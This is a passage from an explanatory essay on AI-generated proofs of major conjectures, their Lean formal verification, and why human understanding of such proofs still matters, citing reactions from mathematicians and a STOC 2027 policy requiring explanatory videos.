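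On November 25, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein ran Comparator, which confirmed that the statements were the same, and all six kernels accepted the proof. A more readable edition has about 300,000 lines. This is rapid progress towards something people could study, but a short formal proof can still be hard to understand, as EQP's was.

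Many mathematicians want the proof explained. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear about it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, still listed it as unsolved in late November, according to *"AI攻克黎曼猜想"获Lean数学社区认证* (2026), from the Chinese science news site 科学网. The prize rules require formal publication, at least two years of scrutiny, and broad acceptance.

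### What understanding is for

Many mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, whether or not the explanation has any further use, and that is reason enough to look for one. An unexplained theorem is still true, and people who only need to use it can do so without an explanation.

Understanding a proof can also help a reader notice that the statement it proves is not the one intended. A reader who follows the easy answer to Erdős problem 728 sees immediately that the question lacks a condition. The kernel cannot detect the omission because it only checks that the proof establishes the statement as written. Understanding is less important for this purpose with the Riemann hypothesis, whose formal statement is short and well tested, than with a new conjecture that rests on new definitions.

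A formal check helps people who study a proof only if they are reading the argument that the program checked. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), which found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved, but the Lean check does not rule out mistakes in the written proof.

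Understanding a proof also helps mathematicians decide what to ask next. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson quotes the first reactions of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and had GPT-6 Astra assemble one of its central claims from pieces scattered through the text. She also recognized that the proof relied on a strange new code, and suspected that a more natural one might work instead. She could raise this new research question only because she understood what the proof had avoided.

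The results announced on November 20 differ greatly in how soon people can use them this way. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three of them by how "digested" they are. The most digested is a human-readable proof that the Euler equations for an ideal fluid can break down without an outside force. Next is the same result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which OpenAI's earlier result had left open. Its strategy is clear, but the proof still needs to be written up properly. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is the least digested. All three results have Lean proofs, so the ranking does not reflect how certain they are.

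Some institutions have started to ask authors to show that they understand their work. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submission for 2027 to include a video of an author explaining the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the program committee says it added this requirement because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but each may submit at most five papers, and submissions are public and carry their authors' names.

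The video is a sensible complement to a Lean proof because it tests whether the author understands the proof, which no kernel can check. It is also a much weaker check, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote, and a reviewer has to judge whether the author could answer a question that the script does not cover.
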